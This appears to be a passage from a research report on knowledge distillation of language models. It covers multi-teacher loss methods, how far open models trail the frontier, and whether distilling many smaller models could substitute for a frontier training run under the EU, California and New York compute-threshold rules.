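A teacher can also change the student's behaviour in ways the average loss doesn't show. Shen, Chen and Mao (2026), in *When Top-K Misses the Decision*, trained a 9-billion-parameter student on two teachers made from the same base model. One teacher specialises in calling tools and the other in answering directly, and every training example went to the matching teacher. The trained student called a tool in 14.2% of the cases where it should have answered directly, compared with 4.9% for a model fine-tuned on both kinds of example.

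To save data, each teacher supplied probabilities for only its 32 most likely tokens. The direct-answer teacher's list included the token that starts a tool call for only 0.4% of the questions, even though the listed tokens held 99.99% of its probability.

The loss rescales each model's probabilities to add up to one over the teacher's list of 32 tokens. Suppose the tool-call token is not on that list, and the student gives it 14% but otherwise agrees with the teacher. After rescaling, the two models are identical on the list and the loss is zero, so training on this teacher doesn't lower the token's probability. The tool teacher always has the token on its list, and training on that teacher keeps raising its probability.

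Averages over whole answers showed neither teacher dominating. To confirm the cause, Shen and colleagues added the missing token to the list. Adding it only at the start of the answer hardly helped, because the student began its needless calls later in the text. Adding it at every position cut needless calls to 3.7%, but the student then made only 79.1% of the calls it should have made, down from 91.5%. Adding the student's own 32 most likely tokens to the list was a better compromise, with 7.4% needless calls and 87.0% of the needed calls made, though each training step was 16% slower.

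Two of Xiaomi's choices should reduce this problem. Its single-token loss scores whatever the student writes, including a needless tool call. Its list version compares the listed tokens' probabilities without rescaling them, so a student that puts 14% of its probability on an unlisted token gives the listed ones too little and is corrected. Models from dozens of developers would bring many more habits of this kind, such as refusals or private formats, and a trainer would have to test for each one because the loss may not reveal it.

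### Averaging the teachers or choosing one

If every teacher scores every answer, the trainer has to decide how to combine the scores. *MOPD-Router* (2026) compares several methods, using three 4-billion-parameter specialists in mathematics, programming and instruction following. The table shows average accuracy on nine benchmarks.

| | Student with 1.7 billion parameters | Student with 4 billion |
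| --- | --- | --- |
| Before distillation | 27.1 | 36.0 |
| Average of all teachers | 35.8 | 48.2 |
| More weight to confident teachers | 37.5 | 50.5 |
| One teacher per question | 37.5 | 50.6 |
| ExpertAlign | 40.2 | 54.6 |
| Specialists, each in its own subject | 52.1 | 52.1 |

Averaging was the worst method for both students. Fang, Hong and colleagues found the same with their same-origin teachers, where averaging closed 79% of the gap to the envelope and routing closed 90%. Averaging dilutes what each specialist has learned. If the maths specialist has learned to give a certain token a higher probability and the other two teachers give it the same probability as the base model did, the average contains only a third of the specialist's change, and that share shrinks as more teachers are added.

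Weighting teachers by their confidence, as H-OPD does, was no better than choosing one teacher per question. The maths teacher was more confident than the others almost everywhere, so it got extra weight whether or not it was the right teacher for the token.

ExpertAlign weights the teachers separately at each token. For every teacher it calculates two lists of differences over the student's 16 likeliest tokens:

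$$e = \log p_T - \log p_0, \qquad d = \log p_T - \log p_S$$

Here $p_0$ is the base model all the teachers started from. The first list shows what the teacher's special training changed, and the second shows how the teacher would now correct the student. The teacher's weight is the cosine similarity of the two lists, or zero if the similarity is negative.

For example, suppose the maths teacher's training changed two tokens by $(1, -1)$ and the student has made half of that change. The teacher's correction is $(0.5, -0.5)$, which points the same way, so this teacher gets full weight. The programming teacher's training changed the same tokens by only $(0.2, 0)$. Its correction is $(-0.3, 0.5)$, which would mostly undo what the student has learned from the maths teacher, so its weight is zero. A plain average would be $(0.1, 0)$, and the student would almost stop learning.

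The 4-billion student trained this way beat the matching specialist on all seven maths and programming benchmarks and trailed it on both instruction benchmarks. This is one of the clearest cases of a student passing several teachers of its own size, although the maths and programming teachers came from Yang and colleagues, whose original teachers improved considerably with longer training. Part of the gain came from teachers outside the question's subject, since the average fell to 51.8 when only the matching teacher could contribute. The smaller student closed only about half the gap to the specialists.

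As it stands, ExpertAlign can't be applied to unrelated models because it needs a base model that all the teachers share. Without one, a trainer can't separate what a teacher learned as a specialist from how its maker's models differ from everyone else's.

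## Could distilling many smaller models replace a frontier training run?

The AI industry is the closest thing to a large-scale test of distillation. Many developers with limited computing power train partly on the outputs of stronger rivals' models, and they have stayed close behind those rivals without overtaking them. Distillation would face a harder test if nobody were allowed to train a larger model, because the available teachers would then be no stronger than the student.

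### Following a stronger model

Most measurements of how far other models trail the frontier cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many of the best come from Chinese companies that have much less computing power than the leading American companies. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

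Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's overview *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cybersecurity in October 2026 and about seven months for a test on assembling IKEA furniture. According to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, the UK government estimates that leading Chinese open-weight models are about eight months behind the American frontier and thinks distillation probably helps them. The longer estimates may be more accurate. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, whose questions are harder to train for.

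Developers behind the frontier would probably be further behind without distillation, but estimates of how far are rough. An October 2026 article in the Hindustan Times puts Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones. It reports an estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft that the gap could almost double without distillation.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at computing power instead of time, and concludes that distillation may cut the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Part of the evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI treats this factor of six as an upper limit because distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's recipe. A several-fold saving would not close the gap in compute spending, since Anthropic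 alone spent over ten times as much in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

The same article compares DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with four Qwen models trained on its outputs. The largest student has 32 billion parameters, close to the 37 billion R1 uses per token. It scored 72.6% on AIME problems and 62.1% on GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, against 79.8% and 71.5% for R1. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% and 33.8%. All four students trailed R1 on every benchmark. Epoch AI doubts that a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its range of abilities.

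### How much of the progress comes from distillation?

In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a November 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, an American official says Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work dispute this, and call distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

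The Hindustan Times article also describes much of China's progress as home-grown, and points out that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. That figure is weak support for the claim, because researchers of Chinese origin don't necessarily work in China. Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

A better argument comes from the order in which developers train their models. Beren (2026) is a developer at Zyphra, an AI company that distils from other models. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, he says that developers use a rival's outputs mostly as worked examples to get reinforcement learning started, and he attributes the large gains to the reinforcement learning itself.

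A developer can also get started without a rival's outputs. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning straight from a pretrained model, without worked reasoning from another model, although this was less efficient. Another option is to sample many answers to each problem, fine-tune on the best ones and repeat. Beren thinks the real bottlenecks are elsewhere, such as in building varied training tasks that the model can't cheat on.

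Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the Olmo models, also thinks that distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows. In *How distillation is used today*, he adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The developers of Olmo and of OpenThoughts, an open collection of worked reasoning, have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and a smaller model often works better. This fits the experiments in which a more accurate teacher with a different origin from the student's produced a worse student. Neither Beren nor Lambert measures the effect of distillation, though, so their case rests on experience.

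OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* of 20 November 2026 describes a more direct test. The company trained two copies of the same student on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from the teacher's exact reasoning and the other from what an ordinary user sees, which includes only summaries of the reasoning. After supervised fine-tuning, the copy trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

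Both copies then went through reinforcement learning. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish account of the study, reports that the copy taught with the exact reasoning afterwards led only when it could use the largest amount of computation tested. With less computation, the other copy did better. Reinforcement learning removed much of the advantage of better teaching material, as Beren and Lambert would expect. But both copies had learned from the same teacher, so the comparison doesn't show how a student without a teacher would have done. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in this, concludes that protecting its models' reasoning may limit the transfer of skills for cyberattacks.

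Closing off the stronger models would test these views. Anthropic says its new measures have so far cut the data that others collect from its models for distillation by 90 to 99%. If the measures last, the lag should grow noticeably if Khan is right and hardly change if Beren is. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies more than large ones. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to do much to deter distillation because they leave the incentives in place, and suggests that governments may need broader policy tools.

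### Whether a follower can take the lead

The Hindustan Times article compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can briefly move faster than the boat but never passes it. In July 2026, Zhang Yiming, founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, gave a similar reason for not using distillation to improve its models. LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation lets a company keep closing the gap but makes it hard to get ahead. He accepted that ByteDance would fall behind in the meantime.

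This comparison fits a developer that only distils. In the experiments described earlier, students passed their teachers when they brought knowledge of their own or trained on checked results, and a trailing developer can do both. Epoch AI lists three ways for a developer short of compute to compete: inventing better methods faster than its rivals, copying their methods, and learning from their models. Only the first can put the developer ahead, but the other two narrow the gap.

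Some commentators worry more about what companies fail to learn when they depend on distillation. The investor and writer Kevin Xu, cited in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, suggests that these companies never master the techniques for taking the lead. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University gave a similar warning in 2024, after training a Qwen model on answers from OpenAI's o1.

The record so far can't show whether distillation itself holds the followers back, because they also have far less compute than the leaders, which would probably keep most of them behind with any method. Followers also aren't the only ones that distil. According to Interconnects, Nvidia built its latest Nemotron models in large part by distilling Chinese open-weight models.

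### When nobody has a stronger teacher

If governments halted all training above some compute limit, a developer might try to get around it by training many models below the limit and distilling them into one.

Weak-to-strong generalization helps less here than its results suggest, because the student's gains seem to come mostly from abilities it learned in a large pretraining run, and the limit forbids such a run.

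If a student is below the limit, its teachers had no more compute than it did, so it has to gain by combining their specialities, removing some of their errors through voting among their answers, or training on checked results.

A company that already had a very large pretrained model before the halt could use it as the student and smaller specialist models as its teachers. This student would already have its reserve, so a halt that covered only new pretraining would not prevent this approach. The result would still depend on a frontier training run from before the halt.

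### Twenty models against one run

Suppose the limit is $5\times10^{24}$ operations per model, and a developer trains twenty models at that limit. Together they use $10^{26}$ operations, more than Epoch AI's speculative estimate of $6.6\times10^{25}$ for GPT-5.

A common rule of thumb puts the cost of pretraining at

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. Each token costs about two operations per parameter to process and four more to compute the corrections. The Chinchilla scaling laws of 2022 recommend about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes the cost $120N^2$. Twenty times the compute therefore pays for about 4.5 times as many parameters and 4.5 times as much text.

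| | Each of the twenty | All twenty together | One run of $10^{26}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 204 billion | 204 billion in the student | 913 billion |
| Tokens read | 4.1 trillion | up to 82 trillion | 18 trillion |
| Times a model reads a rare fact | 4 | 82 across all models | 18 |

(The rare fact appears once per trillion tokens. Today's models train on many more tokens per parameter, which lowers the parameter counts but leaves the ratio of 4.5 unchanged.)

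Suppose a model must see a fact ten times in training to learn it. The large run learns the rare fact, but none of the twenty models does, although they have seen it 82 times between them. No distillation method can pass on a fact that every teacher lacks. If learning is more gradual, each model may slightly favor the right answer, and a vote could bring it out, as it did for Abreu and colleagues' student of 100 partly informed experts. But those experts had each learned different facts and made independent mistakes. Twenty real models would mostly train on the same web pages, and so see the fact in the same four places, especially if developers have nearly exhausted the internet's text, as the Hindustan Times article reports.

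Each additional model also improves the vote less than the one before. With the error correlation of 0.5 from the earlier example, the first five models remove 40% of the variance. The other fifteen take $7.5\times10^{25}$ operations and remove only another 7.5 percentage points. The true correlation is unknown, but Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

The student's size is a further constraint. It has to fit what it learns from twenty teachers into 204 billion parameters, while the large model has 913 billion. If the teachers come from different developers, the student also has to deal with problems such as clashing vocabularies and writing habits.

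The plan looks better if all the teachers share one pretraining run. Suppose the developer pretrains a model with $4\times10^{24}$ operations, makes twenty copies and trains each in a different subject with $10^{24}$ operations of reinforcement learning. No copy exceeds the limit. The developer then distils all twenty into the original model, which gains much of what they learned from a total of $2\times10^{25}$ operations of reinforcement learning, four times the limit for a single model.

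The distillation itself adds very little compute. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on that much text takes about $5\times10^{21}$ operations, a thousandth of the limit. Training on a hundred times as much text would use a tenth of the limit.

This version takes advantage of a change in how developers spend their compute. According to the Hindustan Times article, American companies now devote more than half of it to reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024. Developers can divide that part of a frontier run among specialists by training a separate copy of the model for each subject. Each repeated round would add another $2\times10^{25}$ operations.

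The specialists can't divide up the larger pretraining in the same way. A smaller pretrained model will rarely or never solve some problems that a larger one solves occasionally, which leaves reinforcement learning little to reward. Merging the specialists is also untested at this scale. The language-model experiments described earlier mostly merged two to six specialists, and in several of them the teachers interfered with one another.

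Past results can make smaller models look like better substitutes than they would be after a halt. The open model Kimi K2.5, trained with an estimated $5.8\times10^{24}$ operations, scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026. Less than six months earlier, GPT-5 had scored 150.0 with about eleven times as much compute, a difference in score well within the margin of error. Better algorithms probably explain some of this, and learning from stronger models may explain more. Algorithms would keep improving under a halt, but smaller models would have no new stronger models to learn from.

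### Which computation the rules count

A limit on training compute would stop a developer from replacing a frontier run with distillation from many smaller models only if it counted the right operations. Existing laws impose duties, such as publishing a safety plan, on developers of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, rather than halting training, so they must define which operations count toward the total.

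The European Union's rules count training compute most broadly. The European Commission (2025) covers how to count it in an annex to its guidelines. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the total includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by a model). The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives $10^{23}$ operations as the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model, roughly what it takes to train one with a billion parameters. Above $10^{25}$, the EU's AI Act presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, although its provider can contest this.

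*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the guidelines require the provider of a distilled model to count the compute that trained the original model as well as the compute for the distillation. If this applied to every teacher in the example, the student of twenty independent models would count for $1.05\times10^{26}$ operations, about ten times the threshold for systemic risk. The student of twenty specialists would also exceed the threshold, at about $2.4\times10^{25}$ operations with the shared pretraining counted once.

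But the rule is about smaller or more efficient versions of a larger model, and these teachers are no larger than their student. A developer could argue that only the compute used to generate the text and train the student counts. Either student's total would then be roughly $5\times10^{24}$ or less, which is below the threshold.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, sets its threshold at $10^{26}$ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. It does not mention synthetic data or the training of teachers. Both students in the example would count for about a twentieth of the threshold.

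According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), New York's original RAISE Act also counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from one and the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The Act defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. This clause would not have covered a student distilled from the twenty models, since none of them is a frontier model or larger than the student.

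The amended Act dropped the clause and followed California's definition of a frontier model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Synthetic data | Teachers' training |
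| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU guidelines | $10^{25}$ for systemic risk | Included | Included for distilled versions of a larger model |
| California, SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| New York, original Act | $10^{26}$ | Only through the distillation clause | Not added up, but a student of a frontier model qualified if distillation cost over $5 million |
| New York, amended Act | $10^{26}$ | As in California | Distillation clause removed |

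Proposals for an actual halt use much lower limits. A draft international agreement published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, would prohibit training runs above $10^{24}$ operations. Each of the twenty models would use five times that much. A developer would need a hundred permitted models to reach a total of $10^{26}$, and by the formula above each would have about 91 billion parameters, a tenth as many as the model from the single large run. Lower limits therefore make many small models a worse replacement, at least for pretraining.

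A limit on single runs could still miss reinforcement learning that a developer divides among specialist models. The drafters could close this gap by adding up the compute used to train every model that contributed to the student, counting shared pretraining once. This is practical when one company trains all the teachers and keeps records, but much harder when the teachers belong to other companies, which may not publish their compute, or when their outputs have spread across the web. Almost any new model trains on some text that an earlier model wrote, so a rule that included every such teacher would put nearly all new models over the limit. Counting only the teachers whose outputs a developer collected on purpose would avoid this, but an inspector would have to determine where the training data came from.
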